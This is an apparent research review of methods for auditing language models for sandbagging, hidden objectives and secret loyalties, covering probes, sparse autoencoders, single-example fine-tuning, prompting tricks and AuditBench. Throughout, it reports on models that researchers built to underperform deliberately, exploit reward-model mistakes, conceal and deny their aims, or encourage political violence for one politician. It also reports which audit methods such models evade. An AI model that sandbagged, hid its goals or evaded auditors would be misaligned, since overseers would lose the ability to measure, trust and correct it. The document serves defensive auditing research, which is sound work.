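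The tools also raised false alarms. One AI agent noticed that Baobab had scored 49.9% on the science questions and suggested that the model was aiming for 50% to look neither weak nor strong. Yew was an even clearer false alarm because, apart from its idle layers, it was the same model that the team used as its baseline for a model that doesn't sandbag. The team expected more from a model of that size and became suspicious when Yew repeated commands that had already failed.

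Taylor and colleagues concede that Maple may not deserve its benign label. In one of 3,200 games of tic-tac-toe, it spoke as a character called Stein, who threatened to break out of a "virtual dungeon" and hunt down his captor. The red team had not known about this behavior.

The team based most of its first-phase verdicts on how scores changed with the prompt. It repeated the tests with 16 system prompts, including psalms, a prayer, and orders to answer wrongly. A psalm should not make an honest model better at science, so a higher score would suggest that the model had been sandbagging. But models that were not sandbagging also improved, each with different prompts, and Cedar improved less than Yew.

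Some of these rises were probably chance. If a useless prompt has a 5% chance of producing a rise that looks significant, then the chance that at least one of 16 such prompts does so on a given test is

$$1 - 0.95^{16} \approx 56\%$$

Other rises were real but not caused by sandbagging. Maple's success rate at tic-tac-toe rose from 5% to 48% after it saw a transcript of a successful game. The team took this as strong evidence that Maple was sandbagging, but the opponent always answers the same moves in the same way, so a model can win by copying the transcript. When Taylor and colleagues later compared all the results, the average rise was no larger where a model was sandbagging than where it was not. Prompting became informative only when they compared each model with the one it was made from, which an outside examiner rarely has. Attempts to get the models to reveal that they were sandbagging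 also failed.

### Deception probes

The team trained its probes on each suspect model's activations while the model played an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world. Cedar's scores were clearly raised across many tests, more consistently than any other model's. This was the best evidence available in the first phase, but the team did not trust it enough to act on it.

There were good reasons to doubt the probe scores. Baobab's double negatives triggered its probe, and the team noticed this but had no clean way to correct for it. Maple's scores looked high only because the team compared them with a handful of simple conversations, such as a question about the capital of France. The effect disappeared when Taylor and colleagues used a larger and more varied set. On Oak, the probe failed altogether. When the team told Oak to sandbag, its accuracy fell but the probe's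 score did not rise, so the team ignored the probe and avoided being misled by it.

AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes white-box methods as significantly more promising than black-box ones. The game's rules contributed to that result because they let the red team train its models against detectors that read text, but not against detectors that read activations.

After the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging, Taylor and colleagues tried two more inside methods. They trained probes on transcripts in which a small Llama model followed instructions to imitate a very bad model. *White box control at UK AISI update on sandbagging*, an earlier study, had found such instructions highly effective at inducing sandbagging. The new probes did about as well as the deception probes. They gave Cedar higher scores than the reference model on the hacking puzzles and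 tic-tac-toe, but not on the reasoning puzzles. They did not identify Oak as sandbagging.

Taylor and colleagues also applied an existing sparse autoencoder, trained on the original Llama-3.3-70B, to Cedar and Oak. On 100 ordinary requests, a feature labeled as explaining a programming error was among Cedar's ten strongest every time, and a feature for rejecting the user's request was among Oak's ten strongest 60 times. Neither was on the original model's list, which consisted mostly of features for things like step-by-step reasoning. These differences are suggestive but weak evidence of sandbagging. Cedar's second most frequent feature was for Indonesian and Malay grammatical particles, which have no obvious connection to sandbagging. On the tests themselves, the original model's strongest feature was for explaining why it cannot fulfil an unethical request, although it had refused nothing.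 They were divided on whether the autoencoder would have helped the blue team. They did not run one on any of the game's non-sandbagging models, so they could not measure false alarms.

### What a probe measures

A fine-tuned model differs from its original in many ways, and sandbagging may be only one of them. Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, measured how much the other differences can skew a probe's results. They fine-tuned a small model to fail math word problems when its prompt mentioned an audit, and trained a probe that perfectly separated its activations from those of the base model. Similar probes flagged 99.0% and 99.5% of the examples from two harmless fine-tunes of the same base model, neither of which sandbagged.

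The reason is easier to see if one writes the sandbagging model's activations as a sum:

$$h = h_{\text{base}} + t + s$$

Here $t$ is the trace that any fine-tuning leaves, and $s$ is the part due to sandbagging. In the probe's training data, $s$ and $t$ always occur together, so the probe can get a perfect score by detecting $t$ alone. This trace is easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on a narrow subject shifts a model's activations even on the first few tokens of random text, and that the shift reveals the subject.

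The remedy is a matched control, a second model with the same base and kind of fine-tuning but without the sandbagging. Soopal and colleagues made one by training on the same prompts with every answer correct. Both models contain a trace of fine-tuning, so a probe that separates them should have to rely on $s$. This worked within one training run, with an AUROC of 1.000 and false alarms on at most 1.5% of the control's examples.

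The probe did not work on new training runs. On three new pairs of sandbagging and control models, it had AUROCs of 0.158, 0.128 and 0.489, so in two of them it usually gave the control model the higher score. This is probably because no two runs leave exactly the same trace. The two models in a pair then differ by $s + (t_1 - t_2)$, and the probe may learn the accidental difference $t_1 - t_2$. Soopal and colleagues next trained a probe on four pairs and tested it on a fifth, rotating through all five. They had decided in advance to require an AUROC of at least 0.9 and at most 10% false alarms in four of the five tests. The probe met both thresholds in one test, or in two when its training included three kinds of harmless model. Sandbagging had not taken hold in one of the five runs, which left the probe little to detect there, but this can't explain the other failures.

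AISI trained its deception probes on honest and dishonest role play from the same model, so the 99% figure does not apply to them. A raised score on a fine-tuned model still needs the same kind of control. Cedar with the password was an almost ideal control for Cedar without it, because the weights are identical and the model does not sandbag when given the password. Cedar's deception scores were significantly lower with the password, even on questions it answered correctly, so the probe was detecting more than fine-tuning. Oak's scores did not drop in the same way. However, only the red team had the passwords, and the autoencoder results have no comparable control from a model fine-tuned for a harmless purpose.

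### Training on one correct example

In the second phase, the blue team stopped looking for signs of sandbagging and tried to bring out the hidden ability. For each test, it picked a question that Claude reliably got right and the suspect model reliably got wrong. It fine-tuned the suspect model on Claude's solution for up to 64 passes, ran the whole test at several points during training, and kept the best score. One solved problem can't teach a model graduate-level science, so a large rise on the science questions must come mostly from ability the model already had.

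The table gives the rise on each test in percentage points, including runs that Taylor and colleagues completed after the game. For each sandbagging model, the figure in brackets is the rise that its password produced.

| Test | Cedar | Oak | Baobab | Maple | Yew | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning puzzles | 17 (15) | 7 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Programming | 9 (4) | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
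| Hacking puzzles | 28 (27) | 36 (13) | – | – | 7 | 4 |
| Graduate science | 17 (8) | 5 | 10 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 41 (37) | – | 70 | 54 | – | 3 |

Wherever Cedar or Oak was sandbagging, training on one example recovered more of the model's performance than the password did, which is why the blue team's estimate for Cedar rose from 25% to 96%. The team ran out of time to train any model on the hacking puzzles or tic-tac-toe, or to train Yew at all. The 36-point rise that would probably have revealed Oak's sandbagging was found only afterwards.

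As a detector, the method has a weakness that more time would not have fixed. The examiner sees one number, which is a sum:

$$\text{rise} = \text{ability withheld} + \text{ordinary improvement}$$

An honest model can also gain from an example, by learning the expected format, how to call a tool, or which moves beat a predictable opponent. Baobab's 70-point gain at tic-tac-toe was all ordinary improvement. Oak's 36-point gain included 23 points that its password did not recover. Damage from the red team's fine-tuning probably explains much of those 23 points, since Oak scored 41% on the hacking puzzles with its password, against 56% for the original Llama.

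Without tic-tac-toe, a cutoff of 15 points would have sorted all five models correctly, which makes the method look better than the blue team's score does. But only someone who already knew which models were sandbagging could have chosen that cutoff and that exclusion. The cutoff would also miss milder sandbagging. A model that withheld 10 points and gained nothing else would look exactly like Baobab on the science questions.

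In an informal commentary in *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, Taylor, Black and colleagues suggest a deeper problem. A password-locked model performs better when something in its prompt changes, and so does an honest model with a poor prompt. A higher score therefore doesn't show how a model came to underperform, which is what distinguishes the two. The red team could have removed this ambiguity by first training the honest models to their full ability, but a real examiner would never receive models prepared that way.

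Noise has the same limitation. In Taylor and colleagues' trials on Cedar and Oak, adding noise raised scores more on average where the models were sandbagging, but not consistently, and it usually raised scores somewhat elsewhere too. The increase correlated (0.74) with how far the model's score had fallen below the original Llama's. This correlation was about the same with or without the password, so the increase indicated lost performance of any kind. Noise typically doubled the scores of models that were merely told to sandbag, a far larger increase than on Cedar or Oak.

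Training on something other than the test itself was less reliable. Training on one solved science question raised Cedar's score by 17 points on the hacking puzzles and 41 at tic-tac-toe. Oak sandbagged on only one test. Training it on examples from other tests made almost no difference to its score on that one, and the blue team wrongly lowered its estimate of how likely Oak was to be sandbagging. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests, which had recovered sandbagging models' hidden abilities in earlier studies, raised no scores and lowered many.

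### Removing sandbagging instead of proving it

Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers look into training models on correct examples before testing them for dangerous abilities, whether or not anyone suspects sandbagging. An evaluator measuring what a model can do needs its score after training, regardless of how much of its earlier underperformance was deliberate. False alarms, which ruined the blue team's verdicts, would then lead to little more than some unnecessary training.

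Detection is still useful. AISI notes that a model that sandbags may also be deceptive in other ways, and removing the sandbagging would leave the developer unaware of that. The training also requires permission to fine-tune, which outside testers do not always have, and correct examples, which may not exist for open-ended work such as research.

The evidence that one example is enough is also narrow. All four sandbagging models in the two games came from Llama-3.3-70B, and the red team directly trained them to underperform. Taylor and colleagues think Cedar and Oak probably had little or no concept of themselves as sandbagging. A model that did see itself as sandbagging might be easier to catch by questioning, but harder to retrain if it could recognize training and perform well only then.

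*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, a follow-up presented at ICML 2026, addresses the shortage of reliable examples. It studied models trained to sandbag on math, graduate-level science and competitive programming, under supervisors too weak to check the answers fully. Combining fine-tuning on examples with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers the supervisor rates highly, reliably brought out the hidden ability. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally* points out that these models, too, learned to sandbag through narrow fine-tuning, and that the tasks took only a single step. The method also depends on the model being unable to tell training from real use.

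## Audits of single models with a secret aim

Sandbagging lowers test scores, so AISI's blue team knew to examine test performance. A model with a concealed objective may do well on every test, so its auditor has to notice odd behavior, work out the cause and describe it. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how well auditors could do this with models in which the researchers had planted secrets.

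### A model that plays to its graders

Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second network that imitates people's judgments and scores the chatbot's answers. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot can learn to exploit them. For Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers invented 52 such mistakes, such as giving recipes a higher score if they contain chocolate. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku about the mistakes through made-up documents such as blog posts and academic papers, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, and further ones that it learned about only during testing. These habits have nothing in common except that reward models supposedly favor them, so the researchers concluded that the model was pursuing high scores. The model readily admitted this until the researchers trained it never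 to give the reason for its behavior.

Four teams who knew nothing about this training then investigated the model. After some open-ended work, they learned of one of the 52 habits. They had to explain it and list everything else the model did for the same reason. A team won if it traced the habit to mistakes in reward models and produced the full list.

Anthropic gave the teams different levels of access to the model and its training data. The three teams that could search a representative sample of the data won, and the fourth, which had no access to the data, lost. Each winning team found the few documents that described the reward models' mistakes. A team could then take the list of mistakes from the documents or prompt the model for all the information it had on the subject. The model's answers discussed the mistakes in general but did not acknowledge that it exploited them.

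The result suggests that access to training data was decisive, but one game can't establish this. If exactly one of the four teams was going to lose for unrelated reasons, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without data. A reader of Anthropic's announcement also doubted that the losing team was as skilled as professional jailbreakers, who specialize in getting models to break their rules. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance, partly because a real flaw may not be traceable to a small set of documents.

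### What the autoencoder added

The fastest team found the documents after one researcher had spent 90 minutes using a sparse autoencoder. The researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features the sentence activated. One of these features activated most strongly on training texts about the mistakes of reward models.

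At first, the researchers thought they had extracted knowledge that the model was hiding. They then tried semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. A common way to do this is to turn the query $q$ and each document $d$ into vectors $e_q$ and $e_d$ and rank the documents by

$$\text{similarity}(q, d) = \frac{e_q \cdot e_d}{\lVert e_q \rVert \, \lVert e_d \rVert}$$

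In this case, the autoencoder served as a way to search the training data. Semantic search with the same sentence as the query found the documents equally well, without using the suspect model. The sentence and the documents were similar enough to match because both concern undesirable behavior in AI systems.

Examining the model's features helped more when the auditor started from a symptom. In one example, the model put chocolate in an omelette recipe. A semantic search of the training data for the recipe returned other recipes. Some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were for cooking, and others were for reward models' mistakes. The researchers switched the features for reward models' mistakes on and off and found that they caused the model to add the chocolate. The training data alone could not have shown this, because a document can be in the data without affecting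 the behavior.

AI agents later played the same game. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent that could chat with the model, search its data and use interpretability tools won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its early ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%, about the chance that at least one of four independent attempts would succeed:

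$$1 - 0.87^4 \approx 43\%$$

Interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to winning. But the developers had also used this game to improve the agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

No team won the original game using internals alone, and the autoencoder had learned from text that included the revealing documents. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, came closer to separating internals from data by giving the same hidden objective to Llama 3.3 70B and examining it with a public autoencoder trained without those documents. One of the 20 strongest features was active when the model exploited quite different mistakes, for example by adding needless decimal places or recommending films, and also on the documents themselves.

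This feature would be a good lead, but Sheshadri and colleagues knew what they were looking for. In the original Llama, the feature responds mainly to technical text, including chemistry terms and discussions of machine learning, so an auditor who read only those examples might have overlooked it. The researchers don't know whether it would have helped a blind team.

### Confessions before and after training

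The teams also got clues from the model's outputs, including many strange habits they noticed in conversation. When auditors asked the model to rate its own personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When they wrote the beginning of a supposedly private planning note and let the model continue it, the model sometimes wrote that it should avoid mentioning reward models.

Other tricks relied on the fact that the model had learned secrecy only in its role as the assistant. In one, it also wrote the user's side of the conversation. In another, it completed a third-person text about an assistant that behaved strangely for some unstated reason. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the original study got information about reward models' mistakes in 1.2% of samples when the model wrote as the user and 11.4% when it wrote as a narrator. With 20 samples, the chance of at least one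 revealing text is

$$1 - 0.988^{20} \approx 21\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - 0.886^{20} \approx 91\%$$

respectively. Both rates are higher than the 0.7% that noise in the activations achieved with this model.

Some of this success came from the way the researchers built the model. When it generated text from an empty prompt, 2.4% of the samples revealed something about the mistakes, twice the rate when it wrote as the user. Anthropic's researchers call this an artifact of the training documents. They think the rate would have been about zero if the documents had been part of the model's original training. The documents may also have made it easier for the model to state the secret in other roles.

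The Llama replication directly tests how much training against confession matters. Before this training, an automated interrogator easily got the model to reveal its objective, and both role tricks worked. Afterwards, all of these methods failed almost completely, even when the interrogator already knew the secret or could write the beginning of the model's reply. The model kept exploiting the reward models' mistakes at about the same rate, so an auditor could still observe this behavior but could no longer get the model to explain it.

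### A word, an instruction and a gender

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) compares tools that work from outside a model with tools that look inside it, using three simpler secrets. One model, based on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, plays a guessing game in which it gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. A second, based on Llama 3.3 70B, receives an extra instruction in Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. It follows the instruction, for example by answering in the style of a telegram, but won't decode it for the user. A third, also based on Gemma 2, has one version that assumes every user is a woman and another that assumes every user is a man. If a user asks how much iron they need, the first version recommends the amount for women but denies knowing the user's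 gender.

Cywiński and colleagues used a language model as the auditor, smaller than the model it examined. They told the auditor what kind of secret to look for and gave it one exchange with the larger model and the output of one tool. The auditor then made one guess, or five for the encoded instruction. This design measures how much each tool helps a weak auditor, but a person could probably find some of these secrets by talking to the larger model for longer.

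One of the inside tools was the logit lens. A language model normally predicts the next word by multiplying the activations of its last layer by an output matrix $W_U$. The logit lens does this with the activations $h_\ell$ of a middle layer:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U \,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\bigr)$$

The softmax function turns the results into probabilities. The most probable words may include some that the model suppresses in later layers. A similar tool lists the words whose input vectors are closest in direction to $h_\ell$.

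For the sparse autoencoder, the researchers had to choose which features to show. They ranked each feature $f$ by

$$\text{score}(f) = \bar{a}_f \,\ln\frac{1}{d_f}$$

where $\bar{a}_f$ is its average activation at the chosen places in the prompt and $d_f$ is how often it is active in general text. A feature with an average activation of 2 that is active half the time scores 1.4. One with an average activation of only 1 that is active once in 1,000 tokens scores 6.9. The ranking therefore favors features that are unusual for the prompt. The auditor saw either written descriptions of the top features or the words most similar to them.

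The table gives the auditor's results with ordinary questions and with direct requests for the secret. The figures for the word and the gender are percentages of correct guesses. The figures for the instruction are average similarity scores out of 100 for the best of the five guesses. A dash means the researchers tested the tool only on direct requests.

| Evidence besides the reply | Word, ordinary | Word, direct | Instruction, ordinary | Instruction, direct | Gender, ordinary | Gender, direct |
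|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 1 | 24 | 13 | 52 | 50 |
| Logit lens | 84 | 4 | 19 | 21 | 68 | 66 |
| Words closest to the activations | 85 | 3 | 49 | 52 | 56 | 58 |
| Autoencoder, descriptions | 62 | 1 | 20 | 26 | 85 | 87 |
| Autoencoder, words | 85 | 3 | 35 | 42 | 58 | 61 |
| Noise in the activations | – | 1 | – | 17 | – | 57 |
| Prefilled reply | – | 4 | – | 96 | – | 95 |
| Model writes as the user | – | 7 | – | 97 | – | 98 |

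The outside methods clearly worked better for the instruction and the gender. If the auditor began the model's reply with words that introduced the secret, or let the model write the user's next message, the model almost always revealed the secret. Adding noise or showing the model many examples of assistants that reveal secrets helped little.

Tools that read the model's internals doubled the auditor's success at finding the secret word when the model was giving hints, but no tool did well when the auditor demanded the word. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse to reveal the word without using it internally, so there is often nothing for the tools to find. Prefilled replies failed because training had strongly suppressed the English word, and asking for it in another language worked notably better.

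To check that the inside tools were detecting the secret, the researchers also applied them to the original models, which had none. With the autoencoder's descriptions, the auditor scored 50% on gender for the original model, compared with 85% for the model with the secret. An earlier draft overstated how well inside tools worked on the secret word because narrow training had biased the model's activations toward that word. The researchers corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training.

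The inside tools helped less consistently than the paper's summary suggests. On ordinary questions about the encoded instruction, the logit lens and the autoencoder's descriptions made the auditor perform worse. No inside tool was best for all three secrets. The words closest to the activations helped most with the encoded instruction, and the autoencoder's descriptions helped most with gender. The researchers also chose where to read the activations based on the secret. They used words like "my" for gender and the encoded text for the instruction. An auditor who did not know what kind of secret the model had could not make these choices.

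The outside methods had the same kind of help. For the gender secret, the researchers tried ten openings for the model's reply on a separate set of questions and kept the best. Success ranged from 45% to 88% and averaged 59%, not far above guessing. The best opening was "The gender I've concluded for you is", which someone would write only if they already suspected the topic. The choice of opening hardly mattered for the encoded instruction, where all ten scored at least 98 out of 100.

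### A loyalty to one politician

In Cywiński's study, an auditor who knew the topic had only one detail left to guess. A secret loyalty is harder to guess because the auditor doesn't know whom the model serves, when the loyalty is active or what the model does for that actor. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), a position paper, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a particular actor, such as a hostile state or an executive at an AI company, without operators, auditors or users knowing.

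In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a narrow secret loyalty in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. If a user expresses extreme views and wants to act on them in a way that would help one particular politician, the model encourages the act, even if it is violent. In new test conversations of this kind, each model showed the loyalty about 70% of the time. It did so in at most 2.5% of conversations without the extreme intent and at most 1% of those about other politicians.

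They then tested how much an auditor would need to know to find the loyalty. The auditors used five outside methods: direct questions, two kinds of prefilled reply, plain text completion, and letting the model write both sides of a conversation. Each figure below is the percentage of 150 replies that revealed the loyalty, after a person checked every positive result.

| What the auditor knew | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
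|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The conditions that activate this loyalty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The politician's name, but not the conditions | 4.7 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Both the name and the conditions | 4.7 | 13.3 | 16.7 |

The three models produced no detections in 1,350 replies without the name, and the detection rate rose to a few percent with it. An auditor who used the name and sampled 100 replies from the 7B model would have roughly a 97% chance of seeing at least one revealing answer, if the samples were independent.

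Recognizing that answer is harder, because leading questions often make models produce false accounts of hidden objectives. An AI judge given the exact loyalty flagged 106 replies in these tests, and only 71 of them were correct. A real auditor wouldn't have the answer to check replies against. On the untrained models, the detection rate after checking was zero at every level of knowledge, but this also depended on checkers who knew what a real confession would contain.

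The zeros have a different cause from those in the Llama replication, because Lamerton and Roger did not train their models to deny the loyalty. They taught it through examples of behavior instead of documents about it, so the models may not have been able to describe it. Cywiński's gender model also learned its secret only from examples and could still state it, but that secret was a single fact about the user. A loyalty that depends on several conditions could be harder to state, which would limit any audit that relies on confession.

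### When an untrained model looks loyal

An auditor can instead try to provoke the behavior. Lamerton and Roger used Petri, an AI agent from Anthropic that plays the user over many turns. Its scores for the trained and untrained models were largely the same, even when it knew the name, until it also knew the conditions. With full knowledge, it brought out the loyalty in 8 of 20 conversations with the trained 1.5B model, 10 of 20 with the 7B model and 8 of 20 with the 32B model.

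But the untrained 1.5B model also looked loyal, in 14 of 20 conversations, and the larger untrained models sometimes did too. An earlier forum version of *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* attributes this to weaker models often helping with whatever the user asks. The difference between 14 and 8 could be chance in samples this small. Still, an auditor who saw the 1.5B model encourage political violence on the politician's behalf would have evidence only of poor safety training, not of a planted loyalty.

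A better test is to change the name. On the 7B model, the five outside methods found apparent loyalty to the real politician in 18% of replies when the auditor had full knowledge, compared with 4% to 8% for four other politicians. This comparison needs no untrained copy of the model, but it does need the right name on the list. With 100 possible politicians, ten possible sets of conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, an auditor would need

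$$100 \times 10 \times 20 = 20{,}000$$

conversations. The swap also stopped working in Petri's conversations when the agent knew the name but not the conditions, because the loyalty then appeared too seldom.

These models may be both harder to catch and less dangerous than a loyal model from a capable attacker. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the researchers' own test conversations but only 40% to 50% of Petri's, even when Petri was given full knowledge of the loyalty. In three more 7B models, trained on a smaller share of harmful examples, it appeared in 3 of 300 Petri conversations.

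Access to the training data again made the auditor's task much easier. For those three models, Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random training conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, without mentioning a loyalty. When 12.5% of the data was planted, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were planted ones. At 6.25%, three of five were, and at 3.125%, one of three. Even at the lowest share, a random sample of 100 has about a 96% chance of containing a planted conversation, and one that gives advice on political violence would be enough to start an investigation. However, the planted examples were blatant, and a more sophisticated attack may escape this monitoring.

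Lamerton and Roger tried no method that examines a model's internals, though they suggest that others do so with their models. A probe like the one for sleeper agents might detect the loyalty once it is active, but the auditor would still need a conversation that activates it. Haselhorst and colleagues' method, which compares a suspect model with an imitation, is a more natural candidate because it looks for topics that the suspect processes unusually, and these could give the auditor a name to test.

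## AuditBench: thirteen tool sets on 56 models

For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models and had the same automated investigator examine each one with 13 different sets of tools. They used many models because an audit of one model with one secret can't show whether a tool works in general or only on that model. Prompting tools did better than tools for examining the models' internals, but their lead depended on how the researchers had trained the models and how much help the investigator got.

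### Fourteen behaviors and four kinds of training

All 56 models started as Llama 3.3 70B and play PRISM-4, an assistant from an invented company. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviors, including a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Some behaviors, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation, while others appear only in a particular setting. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and responds normally to everyone else. Another hides messages about the welfare of AI systems in its output, but only when its task appears to be generating synthetic data.

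The researchers instilled each behavior in two ways. Transcript-trained models learned from 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displayed the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Document-trained models learned from 40,000 made-up documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had behaved this way, so their training data described their own behavior instead of only giving examples of it.

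Sheshadri and colleagues report that, at this stage, confession rates were about 51% for models trained on documents and 9% for those trained on transcripts. To suppress confessions, the researchers collected prompts that produced them and had a language model rewrite the replies to remove anything revealing. They trained one version of each model to imitate the rewritten replies and another with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also penalizes the original confessions. KTO reduced the confession rates to about 2% and 1%, respectively. Combining 14 behaviors, two ways of instilling them, and two ways of suppressing confession gives 56 models.

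About 11% of the training pairs for the first KTO models mistakenly had a user's message where the assistant's reply should have been, so the models sometimes continued past their own reply and wrote the user's next message. Sheshadri and colleagues found the problem by scanning the investigator's transcripts, then retrained the models and repeated every experiment. As a result, the success rates in the current version of their paper differ slightly from those in the March 2026 announcement.

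### The investigator and its tools

The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It chats with the suspect model until it has written 25,000 tokens, then makes ten guesses about the hidden behavior. It succeeds if another language model judges any of the ten correct. It examines each model 16 times with each tool set, or 896 times per tool set. One tool set is plain chat, and each of the other 12 adds a single tool.

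Three of the outside tools had been used in earlier audits: writing the start of the model's reply (prefilling), letting the model write the user's turn, and letting it continue plain text. A fourth gave the investigator summaries of the 50 most suspicious conversations that Petri, the auditing agent, had held with the suspect using its standard scenarios. The researchers also made "scaffolded" versions of the first three tools, in which a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs, guided by the investigator's hint if there was one, and returned all the suspect's responses at once.

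Two of the five inside tools steer the model. Honesty steering uses a vector derived from honest and dishonest replies. The other tool uses a vector derived by comparing two sets of replies, those that begin with words likely to draw out a confession and those that begin blandly. The investigator sees the steered reply next to the normal one.

The other three inside tools read activations while the suspect model processes 50 general questions. For the sparse autoencoder, a filter removes both features about syntax and tokens whose features have no common theme. The logit lens reports only the places where the words predicted from a middle layer differ greatly from the model's final prediction. The third tool is the activation oracle, which Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) developed in *Activation Oracles* from earlier work on narrower tasks.

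An activation oracle is a copy of the original language model that has learned to answer questions about activations. The examiner takes an activation vector $v$ from the suspect and writes the oracle a question that contains a placeholder token. At an early layer, the oracle's own activation $h$ at the placeholder becomes

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The rescaling gives the added vector the same length as $h$, so activations from different layers can't be too large or too small for the oracle to use. The examiner can then ask the oracle an ordinary question, such as what word the suspect is hiding.

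The oracle learns from about a million examples. Some are questions about instructions the model had received, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and others require the oracle to give the words before or after the point where the activations were recorded. The training activations all come from the original model, but the oracles also worked on fine-tuned versions of it. On the guessing-game models from Cywiński's study, an oracle named the secret word 21% of the time when the prompts asked for it directly, compared with 4% for the best earlier inside tool. The 21% figure is for the better of two questions the researchers wrote for the oracle.

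*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that such scores can be hard to interpret because an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text alone. The oracle would then add little to what an examiner could learn by reading the conversation.

### What the investigator found

| Tool added to plain chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user's turn or text completion, without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
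| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user's turn | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |
| Other four inside tools, on average | 38% to 39% |

The last row is a calculation from Sheshadri and colleagues' averages for the four kinds of training. The scaffolded tools clearly lead, but almost all of their advantage comes from document-trained models. Scaffolded text completion succeeded on 86.6% of runs with the document-trained models that had learned to imitate the rewritten replies, and on 82.6% with those that had gone through KTO. Since its overall rate was 58.0%, its average on the two transcript-trained groups must have been

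$$\frac{4 \times 58.0 - 86.6 - 82.6}{2} = 31.4\%$$

Plain chat reached about 34% on the easier of those two groups. Text completion probably works so well on document-trained models because it has them continue raw text, the format in which they learned about their behavior.

The inside tools did best on the easiest group, the document-trained models without KTO, where they averaged 46.9% compared with 40.2% for plain chat. Honesty steering was 11 points below plain chat in this group, so the other four averaged about 51%. The inside tools were about level with plain chat on transcript-trained models without KTO. On the KTO models, they were 3.5 points below plain chat for document-trained models and 3.8 points below for transcript-trained ones. These deficits are weak evidence that the tools did harm, because plain chat's rate in each group comes from 224 runs and has a standard error of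 up to 3.3 points.

Transcript-trained models with KTO were the hardest group. The tools averaged 22.2%, and none beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Even that average may overstate the investigator's skill, because always including flattery, deference to users and emotional attachment among its ten guesses would have identified 3 of the 14 behaviors, or 21% of the models, without examining anything. AuditBench's main comparison includes no models without hidden behaviors, so its success rates don't show how often a tool would lead an investigator to accuse a model wrongly.

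### Two secrets that plain chat missed

One model expresses skepticism about AI regulation when a user discusses specific legislation. On the document-trained version without KTO, the investigator identified this behavior in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat and in 8 with the sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder listed features related to AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the investigator asked about AI policy until the bias became clear. However, the investigator succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and text completion.

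In the other case, only an outside tool helped. Plain chat rarely exposed the model that favors Anthropic researchers, because the investigator had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. When the model had to write the user's messages, it produced users who said they were from Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies. Scaffolded sampling of the user's turn succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained version, both trained without KTO.

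No tool that examines a model's internals helped with this model. The general questions used with these tools may not have led the model to represent the condition that changes its behavior, much as a backdoor stays inactive on clean text. The model's users, by contrast, came directly from situations in its training.

### Evidence that the investigator did not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigator, by giving each tool's output directly to a language-model judge. Some tools that produced good evidence in these tests did not improve the investigator's success rate. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

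The investigator never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. With plain text completion, it succeeded in only about 15% of runs on the behaviors that the scaffolded version found reliably in document-trained models. With prefilling, the investigator often chose opening words that the suspect would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding helped because the helper model tried many different inputs, so the investigator didn't have to think of them.

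Other tools distracted the investigator. When it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model under test about a third as often as it did with plain chat. Half of these runs tested ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which the investigator rarely considered on its own. The summaries helped it identify deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but its successes on a model that withholds information to protect animals fell from 60 runs to 37. Honesty steering was worse because steered models often claimed to have faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

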